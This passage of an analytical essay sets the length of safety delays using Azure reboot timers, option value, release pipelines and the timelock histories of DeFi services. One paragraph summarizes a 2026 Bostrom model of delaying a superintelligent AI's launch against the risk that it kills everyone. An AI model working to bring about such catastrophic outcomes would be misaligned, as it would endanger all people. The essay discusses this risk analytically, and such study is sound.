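Microsoft's engineers applied this kind of reasoning to an existing delay in Azure, the company's cloud service (Pandey, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine*). When a physical machine hasn't responded for a minute, a controller program marks it as unhealthy. If the machine hasn't recovered by itself after a set wait, the controller reboots it, which also takes down all the customers' virtual machines running on it. The wait was ten minutes everywhere in Azure, "due to historical reasons".

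A wait that is too short causes reboots that the machine didn't need, and one that is too long leaves customers offline for nothing. If the machine recovers within the wait, the downtime is its recovery time. If it doesn't, the downtime is the whole wait plus the reboot time. Let C be the reboot time and h the hazard rate of recovery, meaning the chance per minute that a machine still down comes back by itself. Another minute of waiting adds a minute of downtime and has a chance h of saving C minutes. The controller should therefore reboot when

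h = 1/C

If a reboot takes ten minutes, for example, waiting another minute is worthwhile as long as the machine has better than about a 10% chance of recovering in that minute. This rule uses the hazard rate instead of the f(T) in the payment company's rule because the wait ends as soon as the machine recovers. Lengthening the delay by a minute adds waiting time only for machines that are still down, whereas in the payment queue every correct change waits the full delay.

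Because of this difference, a constant rate gives the payment company a delay of 16.9 hours, but for Azure it would mean either rebooting at once or waiting forever, since the comparison with 1/C never changes. In the real data, the longer a machine had been down, the less likely it was to return soon, so Pandey and colleagues fitted curves whose hazard rate eventually falls. If the rate falls as k/(s + t) after t minutes, the best wait is kC − s. (The paper prints C divided by k, which must be a slip, as it doesn't follow from the paper's own hazard rate.) For some hardware the rate may rise before it falls. It can then equal 1/C twice, and the earlier point is the worst time to reboot.

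They estimated that moving from ten minutes to the best wait would cut total downtime by 10%. To check this in production, they had the controller randomly use the new wait 35% of the time and ten minutes otherwise, then compared the downtime of customers' virtual machines. The reported cut was 3% for unresponsive machines, and 4 to 5% for two similar waits later in the recovery process. That is a real gain across a service of Azure's size, but it is well short of the estimate, which suggests that ten minutes hadn't been a terrible choice. Here too, waits close to the best one gave nearly the same average downtime, so the team saw room to shorten the longest outages with almost no increase in the average.

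Later improvements at Azure relied on more than a better timer. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that cut interruptions by 26% on average compared with the previous fixed strategy. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports a further cut in reboots of over 36% from a newer failure-prediction system. These figures measure different things from the 3%, so they can't be compared directly, but information about a machine probably helps more than fine-tuning the wait. *Deoxys* (2024), on a system that chooses between repairs, notes that finding the root cause of a failure can take hours or days, which is far too long to leave a customer offline.

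### When the inputs are wrong

The calculation assumes that the company knows p, L, c and F, and that errors don't change in response to the delay. Mistakes in estimating p, L and c often matter little, because the logarithm reduces their effect. Using an average L is riskier, because the errors that staff notice may not be the ones that cost most. Suppose nine wrong changes in ten are obvious and cost $10,000 each, and the tenth is subtle and costs $9.9 million. The average is still about $1,000,000. A delay that catches all nine obvious errors has a 90% detection rate but prevents less than 1% of the loss. F(T) should therefore measure the share of the loss that staff would prevent, which is harder to estimate than the share of errors they would catch.

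The calculation requires an estimate of the harm caused by waiting. Beattie and colleagues had data on faulty patches: vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of the 112 in their sample. Problems took a median of 17.5 days to come to light, with an average of 64 and a maximum of 500. But they had no usable figures for the chance of a break-in during the wait, so they couldn't apply their own rule. They recommended installing at 10 or 30 days, where the curve of resolved problems bends. Such a bend is a reasonable place to look for a delay length, but it can't justify one by itself.

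The detection curve is the hardest input to get, partly because the delay limits what can be observed. If Azure waits ten minutes, it can't see which machines would have recovered in the twelfth, and with a shorter wait it sees even fewer recoveries. Keeping the old wait for a random share of machines got around this. The payment company could also hold a random sample of changes for an extra day, but because only one change in 100 is wrong, it would pay about $240,000 in waiting costs for each wrong change in the sample. Planting harmless fake errors in the queue and timing how long staff take to find them would be much cheaper.

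If no curve is available, a wait like Azure's can still be set with a rule from a computer science problem called "ski rental", in which a skier who doesn't know how many days she will ski must choose between renting and buying. The simple answer is to rent until the rent adds up to the purchase price, and then buy. For Azure, that means waiting exactly as long as a reboot takes. If the machine recovers first, the wait was the right choice, and if it doesn't, the downtime is twice that of an immediate reboot. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that no fixed rule can guarantee better than this factor of two, and that choosing the wait at random lowers the guaranteed factor to about 1.58 on average. Newer work, such as *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026), studies rules that use an estimated distribution without relying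 on it completely.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to the payment queue. The same rule would set a wait of 100 hours there, the length at which the delay costs as much as the errors. That makes no sense if staff notice every error within ten minutes. Azure can set a generous limit because its wait ends early when things go well.

A delay can also change errors even when no attacker plans around it. An honest programmer who knows that someone will check her changes for 17 hours may check them less carefully herself, which raises p. The detection curve can also shift if everyone waits, as with package cooldowns. Beattie and colleagues acknowledged this about their own advice in a footnote, but had "no expectation that everyone will listen".

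## The value of waiting when an action cannot be undone

The cost formula assumes that every queued change is worth making unless somebody finds an error in it. Sometimes, though, nobody will know until later whether the action is a good idea. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) introduced the idea in work on natural areas. A government that leaves a canyon alone can still flood it next year, but it can't get the canyon back after flooding it. An ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out this advantage of waiting, so it is biased towards building the dam.

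Economists who study investment separately developed a closely related idea (Bernanke 1983; McDonald and Siegel 1986). Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, brought it to a wide audience.

### Build now or wait a year

The book's main example is a firm that can build a factory for $1,600. The factory costs nothing to run and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. The firm can't recover its money once it has built, and the interest rate is 10%. Siddiqui, in *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets*, works out the two choices:

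1. If the firm builds now, it sells one widget for $200 straight away and expects $200 a year after that, which is worth $2,000 today. Subtracting the $1,600 leaves $600.
2. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it pays $1,600 a year from now, which is worth $1,455 today. It then earns $300 a year, worth $3,000 today. That is a gain of $1,545 half the time and nothing the other half, or $773 on average.

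A firm that builds whenever it expects a profit would build today and give up $173. The two possible futures show where the $173 comes from:

| | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $1,600 | −$400 | $600 |
| Wait, then decide | $1,545 | $0 | $773 |

If the price rises, the firm that waited is $55 worse off, because it missed $200 of sales and saved only $145 by paying later. If the price falls, it is $400 better off.

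The size of the possible rise doesn't affect this comparison. If the high price were $600 instead of $300, both choices would be worth far more, but waiting would still be ahead by $173, since the firm would build next year anyway. Only the possible fall matters. Siddiqui calls this the "bad news principle" and traces it to Bernanke. With price swings of 75% instead of 50%, today's price would have to be $388, not $249, before building at once became the better choice. Someone deciding how long to hold an action should therefore ask what she could still learn that would make her cancel it, since news that would only make her more enthusiastic is no reason to wait.

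### Removing the premises one at a time

The example assumes that the firm can't undo the investment, doesn't know the future price, and will learn it during the wait. If any one of these assumptions is false, the advantage of waiting disappears.

If the firm could sell the factory back for the full $1,600 next year, building now would earn $55 even if the price fell, and $827 on average, compared with $773 from waiting. But waiting can be the better choice even when the firm would lose only a modest part of its money by reversing the investment. It would have to get back more than $1,480, or about 93% of the cost, for building now to be better. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that office equipment and cars sell for well below their purchase cost even when new.

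Now suppose the price is certain to stay at $200. Building now is still worth $600, while building next year is worth only $545, so waiting loses money.

Finally, suppose the price will rise or fall as before, but the firm must sign next year's building contract today and so can't use what it learns. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) puts the value of this plan at $545 too, so the firm should again build now. Holding actions in a queue that nobody reads likewise gives no chance to use new information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also finds that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the ignorance.

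Waiting must also be possible. Pindyck gives the example of a patent or a mineral lease that is about to expire. If the firm can only build now or never, it should build now.

Learning may also require acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, discuss oil off the California coast, where finding out whether a site holds enough oil means drilling exploratory wells. Waiting then provides no new information, which strengthens the case for doing something now. They think this is less common in conservation, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. The payment company's setting that fails only under heavy load is more like the oil well, because running the change on one busy server would expose the fault and waiting longer in the queue would not.

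### Quasi-option value and the value of information

Economists use three related measures, which are easy to mix up because they sometimes give the same number.

- Quasi-option value, the Arrow and Fisher concept, is the gain from learning if the firm doesn't build this year.
- The Dixit and Pindyck option value is the gain from being able to wait, compared with having to choose today between building and never building.
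- The value of information is the improvement in the firm's best result because it will learn the price next year.

The table gives all three for the original factory, and for a variant in which nobody will buy widgets this year.

| | Original factory | No sales this year |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | $600 | $400 |
| Commit today to building next year | $545 | $545 |
| Wait, then decide | $773 | $773 |
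| Quasi-option value | $227 | $227 |
| Dixit and Pindyck value | $173 | $373 |
| Value of information | $173 | $227 |

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the first two measures were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate, in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit and Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the gain or loss from postponing with no new information. The Dixit and Pindyck value is $227 minus a $55 loss from postponing for the original factory, and $227 plus a $145 gain for the variant. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value also differs from the value of information, though the first sets a limit on the second.

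Building now can be the better choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the factory cost only $1,200, the quasi-option value would still be about $45, but building now would be worth $1,000 and waiting $955. Fisher and Hanemann accuse an earlier critic of confusing whether the quasi-option value is positive with whether the firm should wait, and quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives the correct test. The firm should build now only if the profit from doing so exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of a project postponed without learning, which at the factory's original cost are $227 and $545.

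Someone setting a delay can use the Dixit and Pindyck value to judge whether the delay is worthwhile, and the quasi-option value to work out how much would be lost if the delay stayed in place but everyone stopped looking for new information.

Learning sooner can also replace waiting. If the firm had a perfect forecast of next year's price today, its expected profit would be $800, which is $27 more than from waiting. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $27 for the forecast. Similarly, a company may do better to pay for a faster review than to lengthen the delay on its automated actions.

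Too few studies have measured these values in practice to say how large they usually are. The OECD cites one on Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation. However, quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as the forest's value to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of what people would pay on average.

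### Waiting for news or for a date

In the factory example, the firm knows that the news will come in exactly a year. Firms usually don't know when news will come, and real-options reasoning (option value applied to investments) then gives a threshold for investing instead of a fixed time to wait. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a project's value changes randomly and continuously, and the firm invests when the value first rises above a critical level, at a time nobody can predict.

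Siddiqui extends the example by letting the price rise or fall by 50% again in the second year. The best plan is to build after one year if the price has risen. If it has fallen, the firm should wait another year and build only if the price recovers to $150. Under this plan, the firm waits one year half the time, waits two years a quarter of the time, and otherwise never builds. The plan is worth about $783, compared with $773 for deciding once and for all after one year and $713 for doing so after two. A fixed period can come very close to the best plan if it ends when the important news arrives, but one that is too long gives up much of the benefit.

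In the payment queue, a fixed delay is already the best rule. The only news that can arrive is that somebody has noticed an error, which ends the wait. Until then, each hour without an alarm lowers the chance of an error by an amount the company can calculate in advance. After 16.9 hours, the chance that a change is wrong has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,650, and another hour of waiting is no longer worth $100.

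That stops being true if staff learn different things about different changes. If a reviewer finishes a thorough check in ten minutes and finds nothing wrong, the remaining hours are wasted. If she finds something odd in the sixteenth hour, she needs more time, which is why some systems let reviewers lengthen the delay when they have doubts.

A fixed waiting period also makes sense when the person deciding whether enough is known wants the action to go ahead. A manager who is keen on the factory can easily persuade himself that the price is high enough. Siddiqui makes a related point about politicians, who may change a law in response to current opinion before it has settled. Constitutions that make laws hard to change correct for this. People who may want to leave before a change takes effect also need a fixed date, because they can't plan around someone else's judgement about when to act.

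### When waiting can't be undone either

The main objection to this reasoning is that not acting can be irreversible too. A rival might take the widget market for good during the year. If the chance of that is above about 22%, the expected payoff from waiting falls from $773 to less than $600, and the firm should build now. The rule "wait if the action is irreversible" is then bad advice.

Climate policy is the best-studied case. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr describe two irreversibilities, one that favors waiting and one that favors acting early. A country that replaces its coal power plants with gas ones can't recover what it spent. If it waits, more carbon dioxide builds up in the air and commits people to further warming. A 1992 estimate put carbon dioxide's average lifetime in the air at 500 years.

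Models of when to cut pollution differ on whether irreversible spending or irreversible environmental damage should matter more. Pindyck found that more uncertainty about the future cost of pollution is a reason to postpone spending on emission cuts. Saphores and Carr studied uncertainty about the future amount of pollution. They found no simple rule when that uncertainty was small, but when it was large enough, the best policy was to cut emissions immediately. In work by Kolstad and by Ulph and Ulph, the answer depends on technical assumptions about preferences and learning. These models are highly simplified, and Saphores and Carr's allows only a single cut in emissions. Still, they are good evidence that irreversibility alone doesn't justify a delay. The decision also requires comparing the permanent losses from acting and from waiting.

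The latency cost of a deliberate delay should include the expected loss from harm that waiting could allow. Suppose one of the payment company's queued changes closes a security hole, and each hour there is a 1% chance that thieves find the hole and take $1,000,000. Waiting then costs $10,100 an hour instead of $100. Even at first, waiting saves only $1,667 an hour, so the change should go live at once. The same is true for any hourly chance of theft above about 0.16%.

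*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a similar calculation for the launch of an AI far more capable than people. Delaying the launch gives safety work time to lower the chance that the AI kills everyone, but 170,000 people a day die of causes that it might help prevent. In the basic model, the best delay is less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. The best delay is shorter when safety work progresses very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The delay in this model makes the launch safer, whereas the factory owner waits to find out whether to go ahead.

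Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's result also depends on counting only people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, and notes that he found in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be best when those generations are included.

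## Should the delay grow with the stakes?

The payment company has so far given every change the same delay. Suppose its program also starts to handle changes that would lose $10 million when wrong, instead of $1 million. Most people would make those changes wait longer. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- A larger action does more harm when it is wrong.
- Holding up a larger action doesn't cost proportionally more.
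- Staff don't notice mistakes in large actions any sooner.
- Somebody can tell how high the stakes are before the action takes effect.
- Nobody can break a large action into small ones to get the shorter wait.

If all five are true, the delay should grow with the stakes, though often by less than one would expect.

### Ten times the loss

When staff notice errors at a constant rate, the best delay is T* = (1/λ) ln(λpL/c). If the loss L becomes k times as large and nothing else changes, the logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition:

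extra delay = (1/λ) ln k

If staff take six hours on average to notice an error, a tenfold increase in the loss lengthens the best delay by 6 × 2.303, or about 13.8 hours, from 16.9 to 30.7 hours. Each further tenfold increase adds another 13.8 hours, because staff notice 90% of the errors still in the queue during any period of that length, which offsets the larger loss.

If the latency cost c also rises tenfold, the ratio L/c stays the same and so does the delay, at 16.9 hours.

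### Errors that surface slowly

A constant rate means that the share of unnoticed errors halves every 4.2 hours, however long the wait has lasted. Many real errors aren't like that. A curve that thins out more slowly, called a power law, is

1 − F(T) = (1 + T/s)^(−a)

Here s sets the time scale, and a smaller a means more errors stay hidden for a long time. If s is 6 hours and a is 1, half the errors are still unnoticed after 6 hours, a quarter after 18 and an eighth after 42, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

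The slope of F is (a/s)(1 + T/s)^(−(a+1)). The best delay is still where pL · f(T) = c, which gives

(1 + T/s)^(a+1) = apL/(cs)

T* = s[(apL/(cs))^(1/(a+1)) − 1]

When L is large, the −1 hardly matters, and the delay grows in proportion to L^(1/(a+1)). If a is 1, the delay grows with the square root of the loss, so a loss ten times as large makes the delay a little over three times as long. If a is close to zero, the delay grows almost in proportion to the loss.

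| Loss when a change is wrong | Best delay, constant rate | Best delay, power law (s = 6 hours, a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 16.9 hours | 18.5 hours |
| $10 million | 30.7 hours | 71.5 hours |
| $100 million | 44.5 hours | 239 hours |

The two curves give nearly the same delay for an ordinary change but very different delays for a huge one, so a company that has only timed ordinary errors can't tell which curve applies to it.

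The warning times that Santos-Grueiro measured for malicious npm versions roughly fit a tail with an a of about a quarter, based on his shares for a day, a week and 30 days. A project with ten times as much to lose, and the same cost of waiting, would then need a cooldown about six times as long, though this estimate rests on only three points. But nearly all the well-known attacks in the same study were over within days, and a longer cooldown adds nothing against attacks like those, even for a bank.

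### Where the assumptions fail

The delay should depend on p, the chance that an action is wrong, as well as L, the harm a wrong action does. If the company has a second person check every $10 million change, and a tenth as many turn out wrong, pL is still $10,000 and the delay should stay at 16.9 hours.

For payments, latency cost usually grows more slowly than the loss. At 5% interest, holding back $10 million costs about $57 an hour, compared with $6 for $1 million. If interest is the only part of the company's $100 an hour that grows, the total rises to about $151 and the best delay is 28 hours instead of 31. But when shares are being sold in a falling market, delaying an order ten times as large loses ten times as much each hour, so the larger order should not be delayed longer than the smaller one.

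Large mistakes can also be easier to see, such as a payment with an extra zero. If staff notice a $10 million error in three hours on average, the best delay is 17.4 hours, about the same as for the ordinary change. If they notice it in one hour, the best delay falls to 6.9 hours. The opposite is likely for software, because a change of 5,000 lines is much harder to review than a change of five.

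In software, the stakes of a change are also difficult to know beforehand. According to an article by Amazon engineer Clare Liguori, which Amazon's cloud business AWS (2021) submitted to a US standards agency, Amazon's engineers send changes to settings through the same staged release as new code because a bad setting can do as much damage. A rule that gave settings changes a shorter wait would release some of the most dangerous changes fastest.

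### Size and irreversibility

The size of an action doesn't determine how hard it is to reverse. If the company moves $10 million between two of its own accounts, and staff can reverse a mistake for $5,000, the best delay is zero. A $200,000 payment to a stranger is a fiftieth of the size, but nobody can recover it. Its expected loss is $2,000, and the best delay is about seven hours.

Whether an action can be reversed may matter more than its size, for two reasons. Being able to reverse the transfer cut the possible loss by a factor of 2,000, while size tiers tend to differ by a factor of about ten. Reversibility also determines whether detecting a problem after the action is useful. When a fault appears only once a change is live, the company has to rely on being able to undo the change.

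The size of the stakes still matters for reversible actions, since people suffer until someone reverses the action. Irreversibility is also hard to rate, as Sufi's many changes to the original ratings of AI agents' tools suggest.

### Aave's two timelocks

Aave is a lending service on a blockchain, and holders of its token vote on changes to it. Aave's *Governance Process* sets a one-day timelock for most approved changes and a seven-day timelock for changes to the voting system's core permissions. Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing* shows both tiers still in place in late 2026.

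The split between the tiers is better explained by whether voters can undo a mistake than by how much money is at stake. Voters can reverse a bad interest rate by voting again, but after a change that gives somebody else control of the voting, there may be no one left who can reverse anything. Money doesn't explain the split because the one-day tier covers the lending pools, where users keep their deposits. *Aave Governance. Adjust Level 2 requirements* (2022), by BGD, a firm that develops software for Aave, calls those systems highly critical too.

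BGD doesn't give that reason but lists four others: the stricter tier should change very rarely, any change to it is critical, one or two large holders shouldn't be able to force a change through, and the ordinary tier shouldn't paralyse the service. The point about large holders supports requiring more votes, not a longer delay. Rarity isn't a good argument for a longer delay either, because how often a change happens doesn't affect the harm done by holding it up or getting it wrong. A better reason would be that such changes are seldom urgent. If reviewers take a day on average to notice an error, the formula gives seven days for the stricter tier and one for the ordinary tier only if L/c is about 400 times as high in the stricter tier. That is plausible for changes to the voting rules, but nobody seems to have checked.

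In more than a year and a half, only one of 80 proposals belonged to the stricter tier. It received 1.03 million votes in favour and none against, but failed because it needed 3.2 million. BGD proposed cutting the required votes to about a third but keeping the seven-day delay.

Some services set the length of a delay according to who can act during it. Tally's *Choose Governor parameters*, a guide from a company that runs such votes, recommends no delay if the vote controls only a treasury and at least three days if somebody has the power to cancel. Tally usually sees close to seven days where users may want to withdraw first. This is sounder than going by the amount at stake. If nobody can respond, F(T) is zero at every length, and waiting isn't worthwhile however large the loss. A proposal on Goverland, a site that tracks these votes, gives similar reasons for lengthening a delay at the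 blockchain network Arbitrum from three days to eight for contract upgrades alone. Its Security Council would have more time to act, and users would have more time to leave.

### Amazon's shrinking waits

Amazon releases software in stages, and after the first group of data centres its waits get shorter, even though later stages can affect more customers. A new version goes first to a single machine or a small share of requests, and the pipeline waits at least one hour. It waits at least 12 hours after the first group of data centres, which is in a quiet region, and at least two to four hours after each later group, which can include up to a dozen regions. A typical release takes four or five business days to reach the whole world.

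Amazon waits longer early in a rollout, even though less is at stake then. AWS explains that the early waits build confidence in the change. In the payment queue, 16.9 hours without an alarm cut the chance of an error to about a sixteenth, so an action with sixteen times the possible loss would then carry no more risk than the original did at the start. Amazon's first long wait also protects every region that comes later.

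Amazon makes larger and more critical services wait longer at every stage, though AWS gives no figures for them. Besides waiting a set time, a stage may also have to handle a minimum amount of traffic, such as at least 100 requests of a certain kind, before the release moves on. A service with little traffic therefore waits longer than a busy one, because its errors take longer to appear.

### Splitting and mislabelling

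When larger actions have longer delays, people have a reason to make a large action look small. DeGov's *TimeLock Delay*, a guide for communities that govern by vote, suggests 14 days for treasury amounts above 10 million, 7 days above 1 million and 2 days for the rest, but doesn't derive these numbers. Under this rule, a payment of 12 million waits 14 days, but twelve payments of 1 million, queued together, all go out after 2 days.

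The usual defence is to limit the total over a period. Aave lets appointed "risk stewards" adjust some settings without a full vote. *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* describes two limits on them, a maximum size for each change and a minimum time between changes to the same setting. Under a proposal on Goverland, the level at which Aave may sell a borrower's collateral can move by half a percentage point every three days. Moving it by five points takes ten changes and at least 27 days, which leaves plenty of time to object.

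The limits have to be tight for this to work. According to *Risk Stewards*, Venus, a similar service, considered letting stewards change a market's supply cap by up to 50% without a timelock, with 24 hours between changes and a six-hour timelock for anything larger. On those limits alone, seven daily increases of 50% would raise a cap to 17 times its starting level without a timelock.

Splitting a large release into small independent ones can be a legitimate way to make each easier to check, rather than an evasion. Long waits can have the opposite effect. AWS warns that when its pipelines stay closed for too long, changes pile up and the next release is more likely to cause trouble.

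Mislabelling is harder to prevent than splitting. Software versions usually have three numbers, for major, minor and "patch" releases, and Dependabot lets a project set a different cooldown for each, according to GitHub's *Dependabot options reference*. An example configuration from GitHub uses 30 days for major releases, 7 for minor ones and 3 for patches. Longer delays for major releases make sense as protection against accidents, since those releases break things more often. But the publisher chooses the version number, so an attacker with a stolen password can label malware as a patch and wait 3 days instead of 30. GitHub's default of 3 days for every type of release at least removes this incentive to mislabel.

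### Urgent repairs

Repairing a hole that thieves are using is about as high-stakes as an action can be, but the repair should go live at once because delay does so much harm. DeGov's guide recommends a delay of 14 to 30 days for changes to core contracts, which include many critical repairs, so a system that follows the guide needs a separate fast route for them. In 2021, Compound, another lending service, had a repair stuck behind its own timelock. At Aave, *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction* reports that pausing one staking token took a full vote because the voting system, not the standing emergency team, held the power to pause it.

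Sorting changes by whether they add or reduce risk works better than sorting them by size. *BGD. Risk Steward Phase 2*, a discussion on Aave's forum, favours making risk-reducing changes fast and keeping risk-adding ones under the community's control. Mistakenly cutting a lending limit annoys borrowers, but mistakenly raising it can lose deposits.

Attackers would also want to use any fast route. Amazon can shorten its waits for an urgent fix, but the change still goes through every stage. Its most senior engineers must first review the code and agree that it is urgent, the team holds back other changes, and people watch the release as it happens. This replaces hours of waiting with a lot of staff attention, which is practical for Amazon because such cases are extremely rare.

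### One delay or two

A queue is easier to monitor when every action has the same delay, because reviewers can work through it in order and users know how much notice they will get. With two lengths, a small change queued at noon can go live before a large one queued at nine, so a reviewer has to check the label on each before deciding what to read next.

The savings from a second tier can be modest. Suppose one in ten of the payment company's changes would lose $10 million and the rest $1 million, with the constant detection rate. The best single delay is 20.7 hours, at an expected cost of about $2,670 per change. Separate delays of 16.9 and 30.7 hours reduce that to about $2,430, a saving of 9%. If the large changes would lose $100 million instead, two tiers save 31%.

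Honest filing errors would wipe out the saving only if the company put about 60% of its $10 million changes in the wrong tier. But if the program lets an attacker set the label or split the payment, he will choose the shorter tier every time, and the 30.7-hour delay won't stop him.

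## Timelocks in decentralized finance and the 2021 Compound bug

Unlike Aave with its two tiers, the lending services Compound and MakerDAO have each put almost every approved change behind one timelock of one length. Both belong to decentralized finance, in which smart contracts lend and exchange money and the holders of a special token vote on changes to the contracts. At Compound in 2021, a change went through four steps:

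1. Somebody published a proposal with the exact code it would run, and holders of COMP, Compound's token, had two days to review it.
2. They voted for three days.
3. If the proposal won, it went into the timelock's queue for at least two days.
4. The timelock then carried it out.

An attentive user therefore had a week's notice of any change, but in practice she had two days. She couldn't know whether a change would happen until the vote ended, and few people would withdraw their savings over every proposal that might pass.

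The delay is mainly meant to let users leave. OpenZeppelin (2019) audited the timelock for Compound and described it as a move away from "instant, forced" upgrades to ones that users could opt out of. During the two-day delay, depositors can withdraw their money and borrowers can repay their loans, though borrowers may need some of that time to find the money.

### Where the numbers came from

The audit explains why Compound should have a delay but gives no reason for choosing two days. The auditors warned that one badly formed instruction could set a delay so long that it would freeze the timelock permanently, and Compound's team responded by capping the delay at 30 days. Uniswap, a large token exchange, began holding votes in 2020 with a copy of Compound's timelock and the same two-day delay.

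Tally reports that communities choose timelocks of anywhere from zero to seven days. It doesn't give a derivation for its own timelock recommendations either, but it does warn that if a vote lasts less than three days, somebody can sneak a proposal through on a weekend. The same argument counts against a two-day timelock, which can begin and end within a weekend.

Arbitrum's members supported the eight-day delay for contract upgrades, with 99.3% in favour in a preliminary vote (Arbitrum DAO's *[Constitutional] Extend Delay on L2Time Lock* (2024)). Lido, another blockchain service, has a delay that grows when enough users protest.

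### MakerDAO's changing delay

MakerDAO has changed its delay far more often, and recorded its reasons. The service creates DAI, a coin meant to stay at one dollar, by lending it against other cryptocurrencies. When MakerDAO's developers launched a new version in November 2019, they set the delay to zero. Mariano Conti, the head of smart contracts, explained the choice in The Block's *MakerDAO stakeholders vote down security proposal to address ETH collateral risk* (2020). The engineers thought a bug in the new system was much more likely than a hostile vote, and a 24-hour delay would have made them wait at least a day to fix a bug. Conti expected to add a delay as the system kept running without trouble.

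On 9 December 2019 Micah Zoltu, an independent developer, published the case against having no delay. Anyone with about $20 million of MKR, MakerDAO's token, could approve a contract that sent them all the ether held as collateral, worth $340 million. With no delay, the vote and the theft could happen within seconds. MakerDAO's holders promptly voted on a 24-hour delay, but the proposal failed. Conti blamed the holidays, and also thought that some holders had come to agree with having no delay once they understood the reason for it.

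They changed their minds because of flash loans, which let anyone borrow a large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction. An attacker no longer needed $20 million, only a pool with enough MKR to borrow. MakerDAO's *Episode 74*, the record of a governance call on 20 February 2020, shows that the engineers now considered a hostile vote a larger risk than a bug, because no bugs had turned up in three months and flash loans were spreading. Conti also pointed out that bZx, a service that attackers had just hit with flash loans, had removed its own delay to speed up bug fixes. Holders then approved the 24-hour delay.

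Three weeks later, on 12 March, the price of ether fell by about 30%, and MakerDAO's loans began to go bad. According to *MakerDAO Debts Grow as DeFi Leader Moves to Stabilize Protocol* (2020), a ballot to adjust the system opened at 4:30 on Friday morning and passed three hours later, but the timelock delayed the changes by 24 hours, until 7:30 on Saturday. Within days, holders voted to cut the delay to four hours.

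The main changes follow a pattern:

| When | Delay | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | None | Launch of a new version, with bugs the main worry |
| February 2020 | 24 hours | Zoltu's scenario, then flash loans |
| March 2020 | 4 hours | Crash in the price of ether |
| By October 2020 | 12 hours | The crash was over |
| End of October 2020 | 72 hours | Somebody voted with flash-borrowed tokens |
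| By October 2021 | 48 hours | Probably a new voting contract that blocked such votes |
| March 2023 | 16 hours | A fall in USDC, a dollar-backed coin that supports DAI |
| April 2023 | 48 hours | The end of that crisis |

The delay was back at 16 hours by March 2024, when MakerDAO (2024) polled holders on raising it to 30 hours. It was 30 hours in February 2025, by which time the service had renamed itself Sky. Holders voted on another increase that April.

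Voters lengthened the delay in response to almost every scare about a hostile vote and shortened it in response to every market crisis. Changing the delay when the risks change is reasonable, but a vote to change it must itself wait out the old delay, so the crises tended to be over before the new length could help.

### Two days or four

MakerDAO's manual, *Governance Pause Delay*, comes close to giving a rule for choosing the length of a delay. The main consideration is the time needed to gather enough votes to cancel a malicious proposal. That is D + R, with most of the time in R, because the people who must react are scattered token holders. The manual doesn't estimate how long gathering the votes takes. There was some evidence, since holders had gathered 150,000 MKR in February 2020, after a public campaign, to block a possible attack. But holders who have just read about an attack in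 the news probably respond faster than they otherwise would.

MakerDAO discussed how long its delay should be on a call on 14 October 2021, two weeks after the Compound bug, and published a transcript. A proposal would have raised the delay from two days to four, along with the threshold for the emergency shutdown, a last resort in which holders destroy their MKR to wind down the system. Triggering a shutdown then took 75,000 MKR, while only 40,000 to 50,000 MKR was used to vote in a typical week. Doubling the threshold would make holders slower to react, so they would need a longer delay.

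Niklas Kunkel argued that extending the delay from two days to four would do almost no extra harm. Most thefts from these services finish within minutes or hours, so a fix delayed by two days already comes far too late to stop them, and waiting two more days wouldn't make that worse. The extra two days would, however, be a real gain against a hostile vote. In terms of the cost formula, his argument was that the harm from waiting builds up in the first few hours and then levels off, while F(T) keeps rising.

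Another participant, Wouter, replied that some emergencies unfold over days, for example if regulators acted against USDC or the market crashed twice in a week. A third, SamM, recalled a crash that May during which nobody could create new DAI for two or three days. That is a fair counterexample, since a repair after two days would still have been of some use. Wouter's larger complaint was that nobody had a list of the risks affected by the delay, and so "we go by a recent memory of things". LongForWisdom, a regular on these calls, gave the only number in the discussion that came with a calculation, suggesting three days because 72 hours, unlike 48, always includes a working day, apart from holidays.

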